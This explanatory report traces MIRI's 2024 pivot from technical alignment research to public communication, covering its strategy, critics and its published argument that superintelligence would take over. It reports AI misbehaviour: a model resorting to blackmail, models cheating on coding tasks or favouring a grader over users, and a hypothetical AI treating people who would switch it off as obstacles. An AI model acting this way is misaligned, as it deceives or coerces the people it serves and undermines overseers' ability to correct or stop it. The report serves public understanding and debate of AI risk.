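# MIRI's 2024 shift from alignment research to public communication

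## Why MIRI put communication ahead of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and writer, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For many years its staff did technical research and addressed mainly the few people who might also do it. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

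Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) presented MIRI's central claim to a group of US senators. He said that developers will probably soon build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and that nobody understands such systems well enough to align them, because engineers "grow" them from data rather than design them part by part. The most likely result of building one before solving alignment, he said, is human extinction. He added that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat. A year later, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments together suspend research on frontier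 AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day.

### Changes of purpose, 2000 to 2023

MIRI's founders, who called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then known as "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI led to the discussion site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

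In 2013 MIRI took its present name and moved to "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. It also cut back its public outreach, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a history compiled outside the organisation. MIRI reversed that choice when it turned to the public ten years later.

By 2017 MIRI's leaders had begun to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started a more engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares, then executive director, described its most ambitious part as an attempt to find new foundations, other than gradient descent, for AI that people could align. Gradient descent is the method of repeated small numerical adjustments that developers use to train today's neural networks. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that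 the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, and others stayed to see what they could salvage.

Much of the later argument depends on this admission, but outsiders cannot easily judge how strongly it supports that argument. Soares could not say whether the research failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. If poor execution was the only cause, the failure is weak evidence about anyone else's chances. Soares was just as pessimistic about most of the other alignment proposals he had seen, but that was a separate judgement. MIRI also kept most of this research private by default, so critics could not assess the results for themselves.

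Gretta Duleba, who became MIRI's communications manager in 2023, reported that many people there had long thought it unwise to talk much about how powerful AI could become, because that might excite others into building it faster. She wrote that by 2023 many of them had concluded that AI was already getting so much money and attention that staying quiet no longer helped.

MIRI announced a change of leadership that October. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, had taken over from Soares on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. Soares wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. But he thought growing awareness of AI had opened "new social and political possibilities", which Bourgon was better placed to use. In the comments, Bourgon wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research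 directions they liked best, had found no replacements, and did not hide their despair from the staff.

### The argument of January 2024

In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon gave two reasons for the new priorities. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful, though from a very low level, that governments might step in.

MIRI lost hope in technical research partly because of the record described above and partly because its staff came to think less time was left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. Some of them now found it more plausible that developers could reach catastrophic AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence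 (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's answer of 52.

A LessWrong commenter argued that slow progress on alignment does not imply no progress. The commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever attacked the problem with original ideas, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong concept of absolute rest, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. On this view, a field can look hopeless until shortly before a breakthrough. This is a reason to be less confident that alignment will stay unsolved, but it doesn't address Bourgon's worry that a solution would not come in time.

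The chatbots that led MIRI to shorten its forecasts also made people more willing to listen to it. Once ordinary people could try GPT-4, Duleba wrote, talk of AGI stopped sounding like distant science fiction. Staff were used to their arguments failing to persuade people in the technology industry and had wrongly assumed that everyone else would react the same way. Bourgon pointed to the reception of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, and above all to an article the following month.

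Eliezer Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023. A public letter had just asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to track every specialised chip sold and to set a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. He wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear exchange to stop such training.

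According to Bourgon, the piece was TIME's most visited page for a week. Within days, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary about the "literally everyone" line. She and others in the room chuckled, and she then referred to the administration's existing plans for AI. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, quoted Doocy's follow-up, "It sounds crazy, but is it?"

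Much of the hostile reaction focused on the airstrike. Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even for nuclear first strikes. In addenda over the next two days, he replied that he had proposed laws and treaties backed, like any others, by lawful force. He said the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by a country whose datacentre the allies had bombed. He acknowledged that an alliance ready to strike a state outside its treaty would be extraordinary, and he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before joining the staff, later called the wording a mistake and said nobody had foreseen how readers would take it.

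There is little evidence of how ordinary readers reacted to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, one member described sending it to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the danger intuitive but thought the article overwrought and its argument incomplete. Four friends of a forum member are a tiny and friendly sample. Other forum members feared that the article would alienate people who had been sympathetic to alignment work.

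Bourgon also cited a one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and public figures signed in May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bourgon saw this as a shift in the Overton window, the range of political positions people can hold publicly without being dismissed as extreme. But the statement didn't call for any particular policy, so executives could sign it and still continue building AI, as they did.

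The last item was Bourgon's own invitation to a US Senate AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios" on December 6, 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened by asking the participants for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster. Bourgon was heartened to see senators listen and take notes. Other accounts are less encouraging. Answers varied widely and some participants declined to give one, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), and Schumer told reporters that some people he had expected to be alarmed were less so. In the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, attendees described a clear divide over the extent of the risks. Schumer said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) that the aim was not to cause panic and that AI was less inherently dangerous than nuclear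 power in most of its uses. One participant, the investor Martin Casado, objected in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that those who predict the end of humanity often do so with "minimal or no data".

Bourgon therefore had good evidence that politicians would now listen to the argument, but very little that they accepted it, and he did not claim much more. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", he wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. This argument holds even for someone very pessimistic about governments, as long as they are even more pessimistic about research.

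### What MIRI proposed to do

Bourgon named three objectives. The policy objective was to raise the probability that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientific understanding has changed drastically and states can keep such systems out of reckless hands. If governments lacked the will to halt, the next best goal was what MIRI calls an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous development if they later decide to. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience. The research objective was to maintain a portfolio of projects, including alignment, though MIRI had less hope that these would succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

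He described the communications work as a means to the policy objective, and several constraints pushed MIRI toward this indirect route. US tax law limits what a charity of its kind may spend on influencing legislation, and the time of salaried staff counts toward the limit. One of its staff also conceded in October 2023 that dealing directly with policymakers was well outside MIRI's expertise. MIRI could, however, explain its views to the public freely. Duleba hoped that the public would grow alarmed and demand action, and that legislators would respond by restricting the training of frontier systems and the sale of the chips that training requires. Bourgon thought the work would be useful even if the response was slow, because MIRI could build on it if a serious but survivable AI accident changed minds. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI called broad public communication and policy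 change its "new top priority", and a detailed communications strategy followed in May.

### Objections from staff and readers

In a footnote to the January update, a staff member identified only as Lisa dissented from the new priorities. She was evidently Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired as research manager in 2023 and whom Bourgon thanks in the same post. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on communication and policy, but argued that beyond the short term MIRI's comparative advantage was research. She thought the missing piece was technical argument, ideally grounded in experiments, addressed to government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in the laboratories, and that philosophical argument aimed at the public would not fill that gap. She also expected more from a scientific consensus and from influence on the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three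 years.

Duleba had already given something like the opposing view. She wrote that what MIRI most needed to explain was nowhere near the research frontier, because reporters ask why people cannot just unplug a dangerous AI, and answering that takes no research background. Both views could be right about their own audience, since answering reporters' questions about unplugging an AI takes different work from answering regulators' questions about safety standards. MIRI did start a technical AI governance programme later in 2024.

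In a harsher objection, one LessWrong commenter wrote that by "giving up" MIRI had probably done net harm, because it had demoralised young people who might have solved the problem. Another critic expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to succeed only in putting people off technical research. Someone replying on LessWrong agreed that the news was demoralising but argued that people should do what they think works, rather than keep up a hopeless effort so that others will go on trying. That answers the charge of bad faith, but not the practical worry that the discouragement did real harm if MIRI was wrong about the odds of technical success. "Giving up" overstates the change, since MIRI continued to fund alignment research.

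In the discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing participant in these debates, questioned why MIRI staked so much on its claim about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky had said that present-day civilisation cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai replied that, if so, policymakers cannot tell whether MIRI's claim is right either. Apparent progress on alignment, real or fake, could then destroy MIRI's credibility on every other risk, he argued. Dai put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half and thought this ample reason for a pause, but he suspected MIRI of overconfidence.

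In a reply, MIRI's side accepted part of this. It said officials can find strong evidence that alignment is unsolved, that experts have not agreed on a solution, and that many leaders in the field see a serious chance of failure. But they will struggle to find comparable evidence that a solution is generations away. It added that MIRI would still say what it believed, and that people should trust MIRI less if its predictions failed.

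The exchange depends on the difference between legible and checkable arguments, which are this reference's own terms. An argument is *legible* if a non-specialist can state its premises and follow its steps. It is *checkable* if an outsider can say what evidence or reasoning would count for or against each premise. An argument can persuade people without being legible to them, as it did the reader of the TIME article who wanted a slowdown but could not see why an AI would kill anyone. "Alignment is unsolved" is legible and fairly easy to check, because an official can ask the leading researchers. "Alignment will take generations" is just as easy to understand, but the official has almost no way to test it, and part of MIRI's evidence for it is in research that MIRI never published.

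## The plan for reaching policymakers and the public

MIRI published its *2024 Communications Strategy* on May 29, 2024. In it, Gretta Duleba wrote that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She added in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy, and that MIRI wants people to build them once they know how to do so safely.

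### Why MIRI distrusted compromise

Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions. Duleba feared that this bargaining would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was ineffective. MIRI thinks a single misaligned superintelligence, built anywhere, would kill everyone, so it sees far less value in a law that stops most dangerous projects than in one that stops them all. Duleba concluded that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that such a system would kill everyone, including their own children.

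Both parts of that claim are open to doubt. Legislators often act on expert advice whose reasoning they could not reproduce. And a legislator who fully understands the danger may still refuse to halt AI development for fear that another country will continue. Duleba's argument is more convincing as a point about bargaining, since people who don't understand why a provision matters will trade it away.

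In the meantime, MIRI made what Duleba called a less dramatic request, for an off switch. She wanted laboratories and governments to set up international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous project, along with working procedures for using them. Officials could agree to this without yet accepting that the danger is real.

One LessWrong reader asked MIRI what such controls would achieve. The reader argued that if a pause only banned training runs larger than the largest so far, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, mostly through small test runs. The reader estimated that such a pause would less than double the time left. Duleba replied that this made it more important for powerful people to understand the problem, because they could then adapt the rules. She also hoped that extra time might bring ways to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could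 work on alignment. She wrote that "we mostly just expect to die" and called the policy proposals "an incredible longshot".

### The audiences

Policymakers and their staff were the main audience, because they can enact the laws. Duleba thought that targeting them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, since some lack the background to verify MIRI's claims or even to reason deeply about them. MIRI therefore also wanted to reach the people policymakers and their staff turn to for advice, especially those with national security experience who are used to thinking carefully about risk. MIRI wanted the public to create demand, and Duleba thought it would be useful for people to discuss MIRI's measures even if the measures were not popular.

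Most of the material for these groups would be introductory. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers. She wrote that they were MIRI's strongest advocates and that discussions with them were important for "putting ourselves on trial", because only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

In this report's terms, the plan was to give most people a legible argument and have a small group check it. That can work if officials trust the checkers. But Duleba did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts or think MIRI needed to. An official who could not judge the argument and asked several experts would therefore hear conflicting answers.

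A reader pressed Duleba on how the material would reach officials. She said MIRI was recruiting test readers from the intended audiences and that people outside the communications team would do most of the delivery. She declined to give more detail. The reader worried that MIRI would produce excellent work that nobody in government read, or that it would tailor its arguments to the concerns of Bay Area technologists. Duleba agreed both were real risks.

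### The limits of charity status

MIRI's lobbying is limited because it is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to such a charity from their taxable income, and in return it must restrict its lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation by approaching legislators or urging the public to contact them.

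MIRI's charity status limits its lobbying, so it worked with organisations that are legally freer to lobby. In 2023, Duleba named the Center for AI Policy as one group that MIRI advised. When forum user Roko asked in 2024 what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team mentioned "some work in DC", limited by that status.

Legal limits on lobbying only partly explain why MIRI chose this indirect route. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, a charity can fairly easily set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which allows much more lobbying. Duleba thought partnerships were a better use of MIRI's resources than a policy division of its own.

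### Rock and wave content

Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as websites and books that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. Each was supposed to lead people to the other. For example, a woman who has never thought about the subject might hear someone from MIRI on a talk show, look the organisation up, and read its website or a book, which would leave her better informed and more worried. She might then subscribe to the newsletter or follow MIRI on social media, where regular posts would remind her of the subject and sometimes lead her back to the longer explanations.

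Duleba called these standard tactics. She found the cycle useful mainly for identifying where MIRI might be losing people, which was at almost every stage. She decided to start with rock content: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out.

This left the start of the cycle weak, because the woman in the example has to hear of MIRI before she can look it up. In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a reader asked whether MIRI had a statement on recent events at OpenAI. MIRI replied that it was still "pretty weak" at commenting on current events and that its recent hires preferred to write durable material.

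Duleba also listed what the team would leave alone:

- It would not organise protests or grass-roots campaigns, though some staff protested as individuals.
- It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. Others were already doing so, and she thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying capabilities, it would be too late.
- It would not try to make Eliezer Yudkowsky more famous. MIRI was already short of his time and energy and wanted to find another spokesperson.

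The decision about demonstrations had a drawback, because a demonstration is one of the few kinds of evidence that non-specialists can see for themselves, even if it shows only an early form of the danger.

### The decision to be blunt

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window, and build up credibility without losing any by seeming weird. She rejected the advice, writing that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it, and gave three reasons. Many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Her most important reason was that she thought only the full message would motivate measures as drastic as those MIRI wanted.

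The argument from other organisations' caution is the easiest to accept, because it holds even if they are right to be cautious. Duleba offered no evidence that audiences respond better to bluntness, and a LessWrong reader asked why MIRI expected it to work better than what experts recommend. MIRI's side replied that people automatically discount speech they recognise as political. The reader answered that the experts presumably know this too, and asked MIRI to weigh the risks of backlash and polarisation. Someone defending MIRI then asked which expert the reader had in mind, and argued that slowly building connections suits some political problems but not one that needs fast, aggressive action by several countries.

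The reader had no particular expert in mind but did identify the source of the disagreement. People who expect more time and a better outcome, as this reader did, have more to lose from a strategy that could go very well or very badly. MIRI expected to lose by default, so it found such a strategy more appealing.

Another commenter was harsher, writing that "if you behave like lunatics, people will treat you as such", and advised MIRI to talk about things people already dislike about AI, such as job losses and copyright infringement.

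In the 2025 online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares responded to the advice to avoid talking about extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argued that people notice when advocates promote a concern that the advocates themselves consider secondary, and then trust them less. He added that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one. He also thought the caution was unnecessary. He recalled a dinner where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

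The anecdote shows that some politicians can discuss extinction without embarrassment. But the official already held this view, and politicians who have dinner with Soares are not a representative sample. Soares also wrote that years of milder messaging about bioterrorism had produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. His complaint is fair, but blunt messaging had not produced a halt by then either.

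MIRI's one clear admission of error came from Duleba, who regretted that the blunt sentence about airstrikes in the TIME article was not clearer but did not withdraw the policy.

Other critics thought MIRI was not being candid enough. One argued that if a misaligned AI took over, it was less than 50 per cent likely that literally everyone would die. The AI might care about people very slightly, or have trade-like reasons to spare them, and keeping them alive would require little from it. This critic still thought there was a substantial chance of a billion or more deaths, and suggested the phrase "AIs might violently takeover the world". Duleba replied that this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which people can still fight back, and that explaining the more exotic possibilities was not a useful way "to spend weirdness points".

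A third participant pointed out that her strategy had rejected advice to hoard exactly those points. Someone on MIRI's side answered that the staff would not be comfortable saying AI will kill everyone if they thought it would probably leave a few people alive. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of dishonesty, but it also shows that MIRI, like the organisations it criticised, was deciding which complications its audience needed to hear.

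### Forums or journals

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how publishing MIRI's main views on LessWrong, rather than in peer-reviewed journals or the press, would help convince decision-makers. The main answer apparently came from another forum member, who referred to MIRI in the third person. This person wrote that nobody can publish in a journal or newspaper on demand, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. By their estimate, a newspaper article takes weeks if the writer knows a friendly journalist, and a journal article takes ten to a hundred times longer.

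A critic replied that this is not necessarily good, because experts review journal articles, whereas many forum readers cannot tell truth from convincing nonsense. The critic added that MIRI had held its views for decades, so the delay should not have mattered. Years earlier, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, its own side had defended publishing outside journals, arguing that journals are slow, closed to most people outside universities and hardly read.

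Speed is a weak reason to keep a long-held central argument out of journals, though it is a good reason to comment on the news in a blog post. Another LessWrong reader went further, saying policymakers should ignore calls for a shutdown until established researchers broadly agree. A different commenter replied that almost no policy question meets that standard. Even so, MIRI could have submitted more of its case to specialists outside its circle, which would have suited its wish for scrutiny.

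### Writing in "hard mode"

Mitchell Howe, a high school English teacher for nineteen years, joined the communications team in April 2024. About six months later, he described the team's rules in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*. Writers say what they think, even when it makes them seem less respectable, and say nothing they do not believe. They label guesses as guesses and do not knowingly use weak arguments. They ask for exactly what they think is necessary, so their call for a halt lasting decades is not a negotiating tactic. They also avoid crowd-pleasing lines and anything that sounds partisan.

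Howe found these rules hard to apply when writing for people who won't work through dense passages full of precise terms. He feared that if he made the text engaging, readers would suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives. He said the high standards were the best explanation for MIRI's disappointing output.

Howe also wrote that MIRI was "barely in the persuasion business at all". He said it was presenting facts, and compared the claim that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival to the fact that water flows downhill. This is an odd description of a team whose objective was to convince governments. Anyone can watch water flow downhill, but newcomers need MIRI to explain and justify the claim about AI.

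On LessWrong, where the post appeared as *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one reader argued that MIRI's certainty was hurting its credibility. The reader thought it would be more accurate and effective to say that experts disagree widely and that nobody should build such systems before knowing they are safe. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and does not claim to represent a consensus. The reader answered that MIRI could mention the disagreement alongside its own opinion, which would take one extra sentence and give officials something they could check.

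### The first year

In May 2024 Duleba told readers she hoped that by the end of the year new staff would be writing for MIRI without close supervision, the team would be publishing much faster and answering more press requests, and allies would report that its material helped them in policy conversations. She described failure as everything still depending on a few people, the book being stuck, or MIRI having produced nothing.

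The results were mixed. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* reported that the team began the year with two people, Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work since 2014. It hired Harlan Stewart in February and Howe and Joe Rogero in late April. Stewart revived the newsletter, and Yudkowsky appeared on PBS News Hour, but media demand for MIRI's spokespeople was lower than in 2023. The new website missed its planned 2024 launch dates and opened quietly a few weeks before the recap appeared. Trouble with web developers and changes of strategy caused some of the delay, but the biggest problem was the text, which went through many false starts as the writers tried to make it both approachable and precise. The book and the online reference were still in progress.

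Staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but Howe was surprised by how much they disagreed about what readers think. Senior staff had spent years dealing with clever people who misunderstood MIRI's arguments in particular ways. The new writers were used to explaining difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, some of whom struggle with technical arguments. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring, Duleba had concluded that these differences were a major obstacle to finishing anything.

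Staff settled some of the disagreements at a retreat in August, and the team began testing others. Rogero tried services for rapid message testing. Duleba collected her colleagues' views on how the argument fits together and how people respond to it, then checked them in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe said this worked "with some success" but gave no figures, and he described the results as new hypotheses that still needed testing. MIRI had therefore chosen its tone and begun its largest writing projects before it had much evidence about how newcomers would react.

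At the end of the year, Duleba stepped back from managing the team so that she could work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team planned to err instead toward publishing on time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

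## The published case and whether outsiders can follow and check it

MIRI explained its case at four lengths, the shortest of which is the Briefing. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a longer explainer, appeared on its website with a summary in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers with a large online supplement.

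The Briefing is for people who want MIRI's position quickly, so it has little room to defend each claim. *The Problem* takes about 39 minutes to read, and MIRI calls it the more thorough account. It suits an official or journalist who wants the whole argument in one sitting, but it answers few objections. When a LessWrong reader asked why the writers had not addressed the strongest counterarguments, a MIRI employee who had worked on the piece called it an "opening argument". The answers were going into a separate resource, evidently the book's supplement, which already ran to 200,000 words.

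One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that takes over the world. The authors say little about when superintelligence might arrive, and they put many of their replies to critics in the supplement. A reader can therefore finish the book and follow the case without seeing much of MIRI's defence of it.

### From human-level AI to AI with goals

MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human level, a superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will probably be wrong, wrong goals would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy can prevent this. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless such a policy is adopted soon.

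For the first step, MIRI points to Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power to an AI is easier than evolving a bigger brain that still fits through the birth canal. AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement.

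In one passage of *The Problem*, MIRI overstated this step by writing that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". A commenter on LessWrong replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, programming and even Go. Someone defending the piece's main point agreed that the passage was hyperbolic, and suggested saying instead that people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive. The commenter thought this changed the argument a good deal, because AIs about as capable as people would then exist for several years before much stronger ones. They estimated that a three-year window like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

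The claim that there is no ceiling still holds after the correction, and later events support it. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Sable, the AI in the book, can also find such a proof when the story begins.

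In the second step, MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that produce a specific long-term outcome. This does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, always plays for a win but changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects must be persistent and flexible in the same way. Such a system would treat people who try to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles, since it is less likely to reach its present goal if they succeed.

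Critics dispute this step least, partly because AI companies openly want systems that can carry out long plans. Stockfish is an example of what pursuing a goal looks like, but because its programmers chose its objective, it provides little evidence about which goals, if any, training will produce in a general system.

### Why the goals would probably be wrong

MIRI's third premise is that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they want. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting a particular goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment more fundamental, since the choice of goal makes no difference until developers can instill the one they choose.

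The main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured the spread of an organism's genes, but it produced people who care about many other things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes helped people eat well until they invented junk food. Similarly, MIRI expects training to produce proxies, meaning goals that match what developers want during training but stop matching it once the system is more capable or its surroundings change. MIRI grants that developers' methods are much less random than natural selection, but says the relevant similarity is that both processes find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them.

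Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They wrote that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

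In his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus, formerly of the Center for AI Policy, made the related point that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. The first of his three questions is how hard alignment will be. The others are whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

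These objections seriously weaken the analogy as a prediction. If developers have far finer control than evolution had, we can't infer from the human case how far an AI's goals will stray. But MIRI has a reply that does not depend on evolution. Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of what drives it, since its makers trained it "over and over and over" to sound friendly.

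They also listed six kinds of misbehaviour that they said fit a theory of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this is recognisably human. The list doesn't support the word "alien", but as one reader of their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too. Safety depends on whether an AI's goals are compatible with human survival. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put a similar question in the title of his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists that essay among the critiques of the book, along with a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill.

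An outsider could test part of the dispute by training a model in some situations and observing it in others where the intended goal and a likely proxy lead to different actions. Two experiments in 2026 came close to this, and their results support different conclusions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. Pleasing the grader is a proxy of the kind MIRI predicts, although it is a very easy motive to understand, and safety training might have changed the result.

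Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test scores, but it did not help on separate audits. Developers can apparently teach something broader than a list of approved answers if they choose the right training, but a model can also score well on a test without behaving better elsewhere.

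Neither experiment involved a system that could have taken over, so neither settles the third step. If developers kept correctly predicting what each new generation of models would pursue in unfamiliar situations, even as the models grew more capable, that would be stronger evidence against MIRI, because it would be hard to maintain that training produces unpredictable goals. MIRI's position would look stronger if every generation brought new proxies that nobody had foreseen.

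### Why wrong goals would be lethal

The fourth step in MIRI's argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have the motive and the means to destroy humanity. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and people are potential rivals who live on resources an AI could use. MIRI imagines the AI as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which would mean roughly two hundred years of work a week. It admits that experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but expects careful planning, simulation and very small machines to shorten them.

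Some people hope an AI would keep humans around to trade with, because in economic theory even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

Kraus objected that intelligence is not the same as power. He argued that people could strengthen every obstacle Sable gets past in the story. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could guard their pathogens, and cheap AI systems could watch the expensive ones for signs of malice. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026), a physicist's essay aimed mainly at a different scenario, *AI 2027*, stressed how long it takes to haul material around the world and how hard it would be to prepare a global attack in secret.

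MIRI answers such objections by saying that nobody needs to predict Stockfish's moves to know that it will win. Kaveh denies that the physical world works like a chessboard. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas a new AI starts with only the access that people give it or that it steals. This makes the early stages less one-sided than MIRI's comparison suggests. But MIRI points out that companies build AI to have large effects on the world and give it access for that reason.

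MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be bad for people, just as most lottery tickets lose. This adds less to its case than it seems to, because training does not pick goals at random. The proportion of bad goals among all possible goals matters only if the third step is right.

### Whether there is only one try

Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it. *The Problem* and the book both claim that engineers must succeed with superintelligence on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Much of MIRI's argument depends on this claim.

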